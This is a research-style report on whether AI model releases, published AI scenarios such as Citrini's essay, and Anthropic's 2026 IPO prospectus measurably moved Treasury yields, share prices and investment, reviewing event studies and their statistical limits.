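On a simple average across releases, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks afterwards. In the regression, yields started to fall about 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain the early fall, but so could a cause unrelated to AI.

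Andrews and Farboodi use two tests to check whether chance could produce such falls. The permutation test assumes that release dates are effectively random within each calendar year. They randomly draw one trading day from 2022, six from 2023, seven from 2024 and sixteen from 2025, treat these as release dates and rerun the regression, repeating the process 5,000 times. Because one maturity among many might fall a long way by luck, they compare the largest fall in any bond series with the largest fall in each random draw. For the 15-day window, about 2% of draws produced a larger fall than the real release dates did. They double this share because a large rise would have been equally surprising, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.039.

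Release dates may not be random, however, because one laboratory may rush out a model when a rival releases one. The time-shift test therefore keeps the real spacing of the releases and shifts the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes instead that yields behave in a statistically similar way throughout the period. Because the test requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, it covers only the 22 release dates up to early July 2025.

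| Corrected p-values | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| "Faster" releases | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| "Slower" releases | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all releases together is moderate. The 15-day result is significant at the usual 5% level on the permutation test but not on the time-shift test, and the 30-day results are not significant on either. Doubling the smaller of each test's two p-values gives a single p-value covering both windows, which is 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.160 for the time-shift test.

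### A forecast that labels the news

Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so an average over all releases may hide two different reactions. To separate these, Andrews and Farboodi used the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system, defined as a single system that can pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on knowledge tests. They labelled a release "faster" if the median date moved closer between 15 trading days before the release and 15 after it, and "slower" if it moved further away, which gave 17 faster and 13 slower releases.

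Yields fell around the faster releases, and the table shows that the fall in the 15-day window is unlikely to be due to chance. Yields did not change significantly around the slower releases. A significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, but Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by the size of the forecast revision. The nearer the forecast moved, the more yields tended to fall. For 20-year Treasuries, the rank correlation was 0.59 over the 15-day window, and the corrected p-value across all bonds was 0.003. Over the 30-day window, the relationship was weak, with a corrected p-value of 0.441.

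Andrews and Farboodi use the forecast only to measure whether a release was good or bad news. They do not test whether investors respond to it, so this result does not show that AGI forecasts move the bond market. The release affects both yields and forecasts, so the two could move together even if no bond investor looked at Metaculus. Andrews and Farboodi also expect Metaculus users to update more slowly than financial markets, so much of the price change would come before the forecast revision.

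The label also covers whatever else happened in the same six weeks. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January 2025 and OpenAI released o3-mini the next day, so the DeepSeek sell-off of 27 January falls inside both windows. A fall in yields during those windows may have come from DeepSeek, or from nervous investors moving money out of shares and into government bonds.

Several checks make it less likely that a few such coincidences explain the result. When Andrews and Farboodi removed any one release date, including that of GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the results hardly changed. When they removed any two or three, yields still fell around the faster releases, though some combinations lost statistical significance. Yields also still fell, at least for longer maturities, when they controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone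 of the news. Finally, they drew the random dates from days with other scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings and inflation releases, and long-term yields still fell unusually far around the faster releases.

### The size of the implied change in beliefs

To translate yields into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi use forward rates on TIPS, which are the real rates investors can lock in today for a period that starts in the future. They start ten years ahead, because their model lets AI's long-term effect on growth begin only after a transition period, and the changes in forward rates fit the model's straight-line pattern from about that point. Their model adds one term to the simplified formula, for uncertainty about growth:

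forward rate = ρ + δ + γg − (γ²/2) × n × σ²

Here n is the number of years the rate covers and σ² measures how unsure investors are about long-run growth. Uncertainty compounds, so more of it would lower the rate for long periods more than for short ones and tilt the curve. Changes in g or δ would move the whole curve up or down by the same amount. Around the average release the curve moved down by 0.098 percentage points, further than in almost 99% of random draws, and it hardly tilted. The model therefore attributes the fall to growth or to extreme events:

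γ × (change in g) + (change in δ) = −0.098

If the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance did not change and γ = 2, expected growth fell by 0.098 / 2 = 0.049 percentage points per release. If expected growth did not change, that probability fell by 0.098 percentage points. Any combination of the two changes fits equally well if γ times the change in expected growth plus the change in probability equals −0.098.

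Added up over 30 releases, these changes imply either that expected growth fell by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of the growth of an economy that expands by 2% a year, or that the yearly probability of an extreme event fell by 2.93 percentage points. Because a probability cannot fall below zero, investors in November 2022 must have put the chance of extinction or unlimited abundance at 2.93% a year or more, unless other news raised it between releases. Neither result is easy to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the estimates surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible.

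The estimate has also changed between versions. In September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi put the fall at 0.208 points per release, about twice the later figure. Their sample then covered 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 and included DeepSeek.

The most puzzling finding is that yields fell, and fell most when forecasters thought progress had sped up. On the theory that Chow and colleagues use, news that powerful AI is closer should raise real interest rates, because it implies faster growth, a greater risk of extinction or both. Taken literally, the simple model implies that investors saw better AI and concluded that people would consume less, or that extreme outcomes had become less likely.

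### Other reasons why yields might fall

Economists have proposed several ways to reconcile lower yields with optimism about AI. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to almost zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's account of the mechanism, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may gain little from rising share prices and may earn less from work. They save more because they expect to be poorer even as the economy grows quickly.

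An earlier model by the same economist had the opposite result. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households' wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control, and finds that expecting transformative AI raises interest rates substantially. The results differ because the two models make different assumptions about how the gains from AI are shared. The direction of a yield change is therefore weak evidence about whether investors expect transformative AI, and the low rates that Chow and colleagues noticed don't rule out that investors expect it soon.

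Ricardo Caballero's explanation also starts from wealth. If an AI boom enriches people who are already rich, and the rich save a larger share of what they have, then savings rise and interest rates fall. This can happen even if nearly everyone consumes more. Lower rates would support high share prices and more investment in AI.

Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron offer an explanation based on the government's finances in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make American government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on it. Safer debt should also be cheaper to insure, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of insurance against an American default around model releases. This counts against the explanation, although they looked only at five-year contracts.

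None of these accounts explains why yields fell around faster releases but did not rise around slower ones. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the labels "faster" and "slower" are too crude. On a different Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around faster releases and 0.5 around slower ones. The "slower" releases may therefore have been mildly good news about AI, even though forecasters pushed back their predicted date for AI under one particular definition. Most of these changes come from 2022 and 2023, because the probability was later too close to 100% to rise much.

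### Open and closed models

All the flagship models in the main sample are closed, meaning that only the developer has the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The weights of open models are published, so anyone can download and run them. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended the analysis to 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and August 2025. In the paper's January 2026 version, yields on 30-year Treasuries were 13 to 18 basis points below trend fifteen trading days after a closed release and 11 to 15 basis points above trend after an open one. For all 47 releases together, he could not distinguish the effect from zero.

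The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for a rise after open releases, which some of Björkegren's tests could not distinguish from the ordinary trend. He found no similar contrast when he split the releases by quality, by distance from the best model available or, among the open ones, by country. This suggests that the difference does not arise because open models tend to be less capable or because many come from China.

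Splitting the releases by whether the Metaculus date moved closer or further away made no meaningful difference either. This is hard to reconcile with Andrews and Farboodi's result. Their sample contains only closed models, which explains part of the disagreement. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the statistical evidence was weaker. Björkegren also estimated each combination separately and found that a nearer AGI date went with a larger fall in yields after closed releases and a very slightly larger rise after open ones. He considers these estimates extremely imprecise.

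Björkegren's data contain some evidence against the idea that bond investors follow AGI forecasts. The Metaculus date moved by similar amounts around open and closed releases. If investors had been following the forecast, yields should have moved the same way around both, but they did not. Investors seem to have responded to something that an AGI date leaves out, such as who will profit from a model or how much other companies will have to invest to use it. But with so few events, Björkegren cannot rule out that open and closed releases happened to coincide with different market conditions.

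### Share prices

Andrews and Farboodi also applied their method to the S&P 500 and to Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker. Apart from short periods early in the window, neither moved differently around releases than around random dates, whether the release was faster or slower. Model releases therefore do not reliably raise or lower the stock market or Nvidia's share price over a period of weeks.

Comparisons between companies show a clearer effect. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each company's shares move with growth in AI use. Their usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's AI traffic. In the five days around a release by a leading laboratory, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for standard risk factors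 reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. Releases may help some companies and hurt others, which would explain why the index as a whole hardly moves. Borri and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, which likewise found that companies whose workers do tasks suited to generative AI outperformed other companies by about 5% after the release of ChatGPT.

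The exposed shares beat the others by 0.60% a week over the whole sample and by 0.34% when Borri and colleagues left out the weeks with major releases, so most of the gap did not depend on releases. Published forecasts could have contributed to the remaining gap, but so could earnings reports, new contracts and other news from an ordinary week. As a rough check on general excitement, the study also controlled for Google searches about AI when measuring exposure. The weekly gap was then 0.69%, no smaller than before. But people can search for AI without believing any forecast, so this check measures attention more than expectations.

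Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, studied news about the dangers of AI, which includes many warnings and pessimistic predictions. She collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk from between 2016 and 2025, grouped them by topic with a statistical model, and matched the topics to an existing classification of AI risks. This produced daily measures of news about privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. She then tested whether companies whose shares respond more to each kind of news earn different returns.

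Only the misinformation measure had a consistent effect. Shares that tended to rise with it earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than shares that tended to fall when it rose, after adjusting for standard risk factors. The measure's name is misleading, because it peaked mainly when newspapers covered AI policy, such as the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and voluntary commitments by technology companies. Shen suggests that such news reduces uncertainty about regulation, and that investors want higher returns for holding shares in companies that suffer when the rules are unclear.

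Shen's result does not isolate the effect of forecasts, because she does not separate predictions from the laws, incidents and opinions that the articles also cover. Many warnings about catastrophe would fall under the classification's category for failures of AI systems, but the matching produced no usable measure for that category. Her result also holds for the years before ChatGPT, so the recent wave of AGI forecasts cannot fully explain it.

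### Why the studies cannot credit forecasts

There is reasonably good evidence that news about AI capabilities affects prices. It is strongest for differences between companies and for bond yields around closed releases that forecasters found impressive, and weaker for AI releases in general. The effect on yields is small in money terms. A company that borrows $10 billion at a rate 0.1 percentage points lower saves $10 million a year, which is unlikely to determine whether it builds a data centre.

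Expectations must play some part in these reactions, because a share price depends on future profits. When Nvidia's share price fell in January 2025, investors were revising their own projections of chip demand. But investors can form expectations without a published forecast, by using a new model, reading its test results or looking at its price. To show that a forecast mattered, a study would have to find that publishing it changed what investors expected.

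Model releases are poorly suited to testing whether forecasts move bond yields and share prices, because forecasters and investors get the same information at almost the same time. A better test would be a forecast revised in a week without new models or test results. For example, if forecasters brought their predicted date forward by two years after correcting an error in their method, any abnormal price change that followed could not be a response to a new model.

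## Share prices after published AI scenarios

A scenario that contains no new test results shows a forecast's influence more clearly than a model release does. The best-known case is Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which appeared on the newsletter platform Substack on Sunday 22 February 2026. American share prices fell the next day, and several news outlets blamed the essay for at least part of the fall.

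### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research, which James van Geelen founded in 2023, sells investment ideas and economic analysis. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Citrini became the top finance publication on Substack after spotting early investments in AI and weight-loss drugs. It therefore had many readers who trade shares.

The essay, about 7,000 words long, is written as a memo to investors from June 2028. In the story, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings from layoffs on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Highly paid borrowers can no longer afford their mortgages, and software companies default on their debts because their customers now write their own software. Unemployment reaches 10.2% (the actual rate just before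 publication was 4.3%), and the S&P 500 falls 38% from a peak in October 2026.

Citrini also named companies that would suffer. In its scenario, cheap copies of delivery apps take business from DoorDash and Uber Eats, and AI agents avoid the fees that Visa and Mastercard charge.

The preface calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and says its sole purpose is to model a possibility that others had neglected. But investors can react to a scenario they consider unlikely. Suppose a share would lose 80% of its value if the scenario came true, and an investor raises their estimate of its probability from 1% to 5%. The share's expected value then falls by about 3%, although the investor still thinks there is a 95% chance that the scenario won't happen.

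### Monday and Tuesday

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1%, the Nasdaq Composite 1.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7%, or 822 points, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. The Dow is a poor measure of the general reaction because it covers only 30 companies, weights them by share price and includes IBM, American Express and Visa, whose shares all fell sharply that day.

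Shares in companies the essay mentioned fell much further. Bloomberg's *Software, Payment Shares Sink After Citrini Post on AI Risks* reported during the day that DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone were down more than 8%. Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One and Apollo were down at least 3%. DoorDash closed 6.6% lower.

Some shares rose again on Tuesday. The table uses figures from *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* (Rennison, 2026) and City AM's figure for IBM on Monday. The last column compounds the two daily changes.

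| | Monday | Tuesday | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.0% | +0.8% | −0.2% |
| Expedia | −7% | +5% | −2.4% |
| IBM | −13.2% | +3% | −10.6% |

Expedia, a travel middleman, recovered about two thirds of its loss, while IBM recovered about a fifth. This difference would make sense if the essay frightened Expedia's investors only briefly, while IBM's investors learned something lasting about their company from it, but two shares are far too few to establish that.

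### What else happened that day

IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000 on Monday, but its investors also had separate news to consider. Anthropic published a tool that day for updating programs written in COBOL, an old programming language that still runs many banking systems and most American cash machine transactions. IBM sells the large computers that run these programs, and services to maintain them.

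Investors also had to think about trade. The Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, he had responded with new ones under a different law, and the European Union had suspended consideration of its trade deal with the United States. There were also reports that Trump might attack Iran. Gold prices rose sharply on Monday, as they often do when investors worry about politics.

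Investors had been selling shares in companies that seemed vulnerable to AI for weeks before Monday's sell-off. In *People are getting fake news on their phones* (2026), Lichtenberg put the earlier losses among software companies at $2 trillion and linked them to new abilities of Anthropic's Claude models. Shares in insurance brokers, logistics companies and private lenders had suffered similar falls. One trading desk told its clients that Monday's selling of technology shares resembled the selling it had seen for months.

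The essay therefore can't account for the whole fall in the market. Rennison calls it one factor, and a 1% fall would not be surprising in a week with new tariffs and talk of war, even without the essay.

### DoorDash's abnormal return

DoorDash is a more useful case than the whole market because neither tariffs nor COBOL has much to do with delivering meals. If its beta is 1, so that it normally moves one for one with the market, its abnormal return on Monday was

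−6.6% − 1 × (−1.0%) = −5.6%

With a beta of 2, the abnormal return would be −4.6%. The result isn't very sensitive to beta because the market moved so little.

The choice of comparison matters more. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), an article for lawyers by the economic consultancy Brattle, explains that experts usually estimate how a share moves with both the market and its industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DoorDash's return is normally 0.5 times the market's plus 0.8 times its industry's, and that the industry fell 3%. Its expected return is then −2.9% and its abnormal return is −3.7%. Including the industry removes the effect of news that hit all internet companies on Monday. But if the essay caused the industry's fall, this method also removes part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

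It is also unclear how unusual DoorDash's 5.6% fall was. If the standard deviation of its abnormal returns is 2.5 percentage points, the fall was 2.2 standard deviations, which is rare. If it is 4 points, the fall was 1.4 standard deviations, which is common. The higher figure may better fit February 2026, since Barclays analysts cited by Rennison found that individual shares had moved nearly seven times as much as the index over the previous six weeks. Estimating DoorDash's normal volatility from quieter months would make the fall look more unusual than it was.

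### Companies in the essay and companies like them

The strongest reason to think the essay had some effect is the odd mix of companies that fell. A delivery app, a credit card company and a private equity firm have little in common apart from their appearance in Citrini's story. Traders also discussed its themes on the day. Stocktwits' *Why Is Wells Fargo Saying There’s A ‘Unique Opportunity’* describes a note Wells Fargo wrote on Monday, which recommended buying American Express after that day's fall. The bank disagreed with "negative AI reports in the market today" about unemployment and stablecoins (digital currencies that shoppers could use instead of cards). So at least one analyst thought that published speculation was driving the price.

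A researcher could test this by comparing companies that Citrini named with similar companies it did not. If DoorDash fell 6.6% and unnamed companies with the same exposure to AI fell 4% (an invented figure), being named would account for 2.6 percentage points. Tariffs, the general mood and fear of AI should affect both groups and cancel out.

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) scores American firms by how exposed their workforces were to generative AI, and checks the scores against what executives said on earnings calls. A researcher could use these scores to pair each named company with an unnamed one of similar exposure, size and industry.

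*The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) says that many of the shares named in Citrini's essay fell sharply, and immediately afterwards mentions that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%. Bloomberg's partial list of the named companies includes none of the three, and a full list would have to come from the essay itself. If the essay did not name them, their large falls suggest that something else was pushing down software shares, or that readers applied Citrini's argument to companies it had left out.

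Such spillovers would make the comparison understate the essay's total effect. But the comparison could also overstate it, because Citrini presumably chose companies that already looked vulnerable, and investors might have sold those first in any AI sell-off. The researcher could check this by comparing the same pairs during the AI sell-offs in February before the essay came out.

Minute-by-minute prices would also help separate the essay's effect from the COBOL tool's, because daily prices combine the two. The essay came out while the exchanges were closed, so investors who had read it over the weekend could act as soon as trading opened. The COBOL tool's effect should have started when Anthropic published it. If that was after the opening, and DoorDash opened several per cent down while IBM fell only later, the two causes would be easy to tell apart.

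IBM is a poor case for the essay's influence, even though its fall was the most dramatic. Its abnormal return was about −12.2% with a beta of 1, more than twice DoorDash's, but the tool was an obvious cause that would have existed without Citrini. Both the essay and the tool also suggested that AI would write software that companies now pay others to maintain. Reading the essay may have led some people to take the tool more seriously, in which case the two effects would not add up, and even minute-by-minute prices would not separate them.

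### An event study of the same days

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) measured share prices around these dates, but to study news about AI capabilities. The sample has 31 companies: eight, including IBM, that sell services for old computer systems; sixteen banks, insurers and payment firms that may depend on such systems; and a control group of seven large software and infrastructure companies. Gong estimated each share's normal relationship with the control group from about 120 to 20 trading days before the event, then calculated abnormal returns.

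Gong treats Tuesday 24 February as the day the market confirmed that Anthropic's tool was important. The results depend heavily on whether the window also includes Monday.

| Average abnormal return | 23–25 February | 24–25 February | Difference: 23 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service companies | −6.39% | −0.92% | −5.47% |
| Financial companies | −2.61% | +0.26% | −2.87% |

The last column is calculated by subtraction, which works because Gong adds up the daily abnormal returns. By that calculation, about 86% of the service companies' fall came on Monday, the first trading day after the essay and the day of the COBOL tool. IBM is one of the eight companies, and its fall that day would by itself lower the group's average by about 1.65 points before any adjustment for the market.

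The financial group includes American Express and Capital One, which Citrini had named. An 8% fall at American Express lowers the average of sixteen companies by half a percentage point. Some of the apparent response to COBOL may therefore have been a response to Citrini's essay, and Gong's design does not separate the two.

The study, which Gong calls exploratory, has other limitations. Its control group includes Microsoft, Salesforce and Adobe, and software shares were also falling on Monday. If the essay or the tool pulled down the control group, the study understates the abnormal returns of the other companies. In a regression across the 31 companies, service companies fell 2.6 points further than the control group after allowing for how often each firm's filings mention old technology. The t-statistic of −1.95 is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it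 relies on ordinary standard errors, which treat the companies as independent even though they shared the same shocks.

Trading volume rose almost as much in the control group as among the service companies. Investors paid attention to the whole sector but marked down some companies' shares much more than others.

Gong also examined 5 March 2026, when Anthropic published a research note on AI and the labour market without releasing a new model. Shares in financial companies fell 3.06% relative to the control group over three days, while shares in service companies hardly moved. This suggests that a document can coincide with large price changes, but the note contained new data on how people use AI, and a rebound in software shares would produce the same relative loss.

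No academic study seems to have isolated the Citrini essay's effect. Shen's collection of news articles ends in 2025, and Borri and colleagues use model releases as their events. Either method could be adapted by treating the essay's publication as the event and the companies it names as the exposed group.

### The replies

Most of Citrini's critics attacked its economics. Lichtenberg describes a report replying to Citrini, written by Frank Flight for Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% over the previous year and that daily use of generative AI at work was fairly stable. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster, then level off. He also argued that replacing office workers at Citrini's pace would take vastly more computing power, and that the price of computing power would rise until people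 were cheaper than AI for some tasks.

Flight's main objection is about demand. If AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, prices fall and profits rise, and somebody spends or invests those profits. The economist Tyler Cowen and the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong made similar arguments. By contrast, the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period of early industrialisation in Britain when output per person grew but wages stagnated. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank thought the essay relied more on emotion than evidence, but said it might still turn out to be right.

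These arguments are about whether investors should have sold, but even a bad argument can move prices. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman rejects Citrini's prediction of an economic crisis and emphasises that Citrini's essay contained no new facts. He compares it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened some Americans because the Depression and the threat of war had already made them anxious. He thinks tariffs and the danger of war with Iran had made investors similarly anxious in 2026. He says only that the essay may have played a role in Monday's fall.

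If investors were this nervous, the essay may have had little lasting effect, even if it did start the selling. Armstrong described the market as "looking for an excuse to fall". Without the essay, a disappointing earnings report or another Anthropic product might have set off similar sales a week later. The essay would then have affected when prices fell, and perhaps which companies' shares fell most, but not the general level of share prices.

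Citrini said little about the market's reaction and did not immediately answer a request for comment from the *New York Times*. Its essay had told investors that they still had time to check how far their portfolios rested on "assumptions that won't survive the decade", so Citrini could have expected a worried reader to sell. In April, Citrini (2026) joked that its hypothetical scenarios had brought it death threats, "only semi-credible ones".

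### Other publications

When *AI 2027* appeared during the tariff shock of April 2025, the S&P 500 fell nearly 5% in a day. If a technology share's beta could be either 1.5 or 2, its expected return that day was about −7.5% or −10%. That 2.5-point difference is probably larger than any effect the scenario had. On the Monday after the Citrini essay, the same uncertainty about beta would have changed the expected return by only half a point. The tariffs also affected companies differently depending on what they import, so subtracting the market's return would not remove their effect on chip and hardware makers.

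There seems to be no documented market reaction to *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected enormous spending on data centres. An event study would look for gains in the shares of chip and electricity companies, but these shares were already popular. It would also need a date on which many investors learned of the forecast at once, and readers discovered the essays over weeks.

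Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, also published a viral forecast in early 2026. It compared the position of office workers to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached most Americans. Lichtenberg considers the essay similar in reach and tone to Citrini's and describes trading in response to both, but gives no separate price change for Shumer's. Shumer's essay also came out during the software sell-off, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

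In September 2026, the heads of three large AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called over a weekend for slower development of AI. On Monday morning, according to TheStreet Pro's *Equity Slide Resumes, Pressured by AI Concerns and Oil Prices* (2026), Nvidia was down 2.5%, AMD over 5% and the chip company Marvell over 7.4%. The S&P 500 was down 0.8% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 was down 1.8%, so Nvidia had fallen 1.7 percentage points more than the S&P 500 and 0.7 points more than the Nasdaq-100. Oil prices had also jumped after drone strikes closed a Saudi pipeline.

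Even a clear effect would mean something different here, because Amodei and his peers decide how many chips their companies buy. A call from them to slow down is therefore news about their own future orders, whereas Citrini has no such control over the companies in its scenario.

Much larger falls have happened without any prominent new scenario. The Dow lost 1,101 points on 19 November 2026, and analysts told CBS News that no single event explained the fall (*Stocks plunge as investors take cover amid growing uncertainty*, 2026). The next day the S&P 500 fell 3.7% and Nvidia fell 13.8%. WLRN's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) mentions doubts about AI companies' spending, election victories for candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction, and a scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive.

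By then the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its record of 6 October 2026, the month in which Citrini's fictional market peaks. But the causes of the two falls were nearly opposite. In the essay, shares collapse because AI works so well that people lose their jobs, whereas in November investors feared that AI would not earn enough to justify its cost.

### From share prices to investment

When DoorDash's shares fall, its shareholders become poorer but the company has as much cash as before. The fall affects investment only if it lasts long enough to make raising money more expensive, or if it persuades managers that their plans are mistaken. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman Sachs estimated that a 10% fall in share prices lasting through the second quarter of 2026 would cut US economic growth by about half a percentage point, partly by reducing business investment. The S&P 500's fall on Monday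 was a tenth of that size, and the index regained most of it within a day.

The essay could also have either raised or lowered spending on AI. The companies it hurt were mostly middlemen and lenders, which do not build the large data centres. In Citrini's story, companies keep buying more computing power as the economy sinks, so a reader who believed it had some reason to sell DoorDash shares and buy chipmakers. Another reader might have concluded that a collapse in consumer spending would eventually hurt chipmakers too.

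A change in investment would show up in companies' budgets months later. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang replied to the essay on X that shopping by AI agents would transform the industry and that "the industry is going to need to adapt to it". His post counts as a citation on the ladder of evidence. If DoorDash later spent more on software for AI agents, its planning papers from before 22 February would show whether it had already planned to.

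## Forecasts in prospectuses and other investor documents

A company must publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks before its initial public offering (IPO), when it first sells shares to the public. Prospectuses are a good place to look for the influence of forecasts because their readers are deciding whether to invest. The largest IPO so far began when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026.

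According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and sold about 980 million of them for $81.3 billion. Six technology companies, including Nvidia and Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Trading opened the next day at $111.50. These figures show demand for the shares, but not whether a forecast persuaded investors to buy them.

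### What Anthropic predicted

The prospectus and its amendments contain several kinds of claim that bear on the future, and not all of them are predictions.

| Claim | Type | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031 | Market-size forecast | Only by estimating growth without AI |
| Knowledge workers produced over $40 trillion of value in 2025 | Estimate of the recent past | Wage and output statistics |
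| AI will change the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did | Prediction without a date | Hardly at all |
| AI may soon speed up AI development dramatically | Capability forecast | Mostly through Anthropic's own tests |
| Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases | Contracts that imply a forecast of demand | Later accounts |

The $22.5 trillion figure comes from IDC, a market-research firm. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* quotes Anthropic as saying of it, "We believe the impact could be even greater." Anthropic's use of the forecast looks symbolic. If IDC had forecast $15 trillion, Anthropic could have cited that number with the same comment, without having to change its plans.

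The $40 trillion is about a third of the world's yearly output, which Mint puts at $118 trillion. It becomes a forecast only if a reader assumes that AI companies will capture some share of it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. At that rate it would earn about $68 billion a year, or 0.17% of $40 trillion. That percentage doesn't show how fast Anthropic will grow, though an investor may take it to mean that the company has plenty of room to do so.

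An older belief probably had more influence on what Anthropic buys. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for a venture-capital firm, quotes Dario Amodei on why he and his co-founders left OpenAI. They believed that models would keep improving, with almost no limit, as developers used more computing power. The belief predates all of Anthropic's spending, and it implies buying more computing power. But four of the seven co-founders helped write the 2020 paper that made these scaling trends famous. They would have known about the trends even if nobody had published them, so publication can have changed only what other companies and investors did.

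Anthropic's boldest capability forecast is in the risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists what could go wrong. The company added it in an amendment on 2 November. According to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic warned that AI might soon accelerate progress enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. It based the warning on internal measurements and its expectations for the next generation of models, and judged that no existing model had crossed the threshold. It also admitted that it had previously failed to notice a large speed-up in its research while it was happening. Investors can also learn about AI capabilities from the warning, because Anthropic has seen results that they have not.

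Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further and reads the October filing as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. If he is right, Anthropic uses its own forecast in planning, which is the third rung of the ladder of evidence. The filing can't show how much less the company would spend if it expected slower progress.

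Searching the prospectus for METR, *AI 2027* or Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, would show little about their influence, because citations are weak evidence of it.

The contracts are better evidence of what Anthropic expects, because it loses money if it is wrong. Spread evenly over ten years, the $895.4 billion comes to about $90 billion a year, well above the current yearly rate of revenue. Anthropic must therefore expect to grow or to keep raising money. Mint reports that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its agreements for computing capacity. However, either side can end the $120.5 billion agreement with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, at 90 days' notice, so that agreement is weak evidence of how much demand Anthropic expects in 2029.

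The prospectus forecasts cannot have raised the money for the Amazon and SpaceXAI agreements, because Anthropic had already signed them. Hindustan Times dates the Amazon agreement, worth at least $110 billion, to April 2026, and the SpaceXAI agreements to between May and October. The hope of a successful IPO may, however, have made Anthropic more willing to sign them.

### What investors had to believe

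At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it has promised to employees and others. The second figure is about 22 times its yearly rate of revenue, so buyers must have had some forecast in mind. Suppose that investors want a return of 10% a year, that revenue grows at a rate g for ten years, and that the company is then worth five times its revenue. Ignoring dividends and new shares, its value today in trillions of dollars is

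5 × 0.068 × (1 + g)¹⁰ / 1.1¹⁰

The company is worth $1.55 trillion if it grows 28% a year and $0.81 trillion if it grows 20%. A forecast that moved investors from one growth estimate to the other could therefore nearly double or halve the price. The size of the market hardly matters in this example. Even at 28% growth, revenue after ten years would be about $800 billion, which is 2% of the estimated $40 trillion market, and an estimate of $20 trillion would also have left plenty of room.

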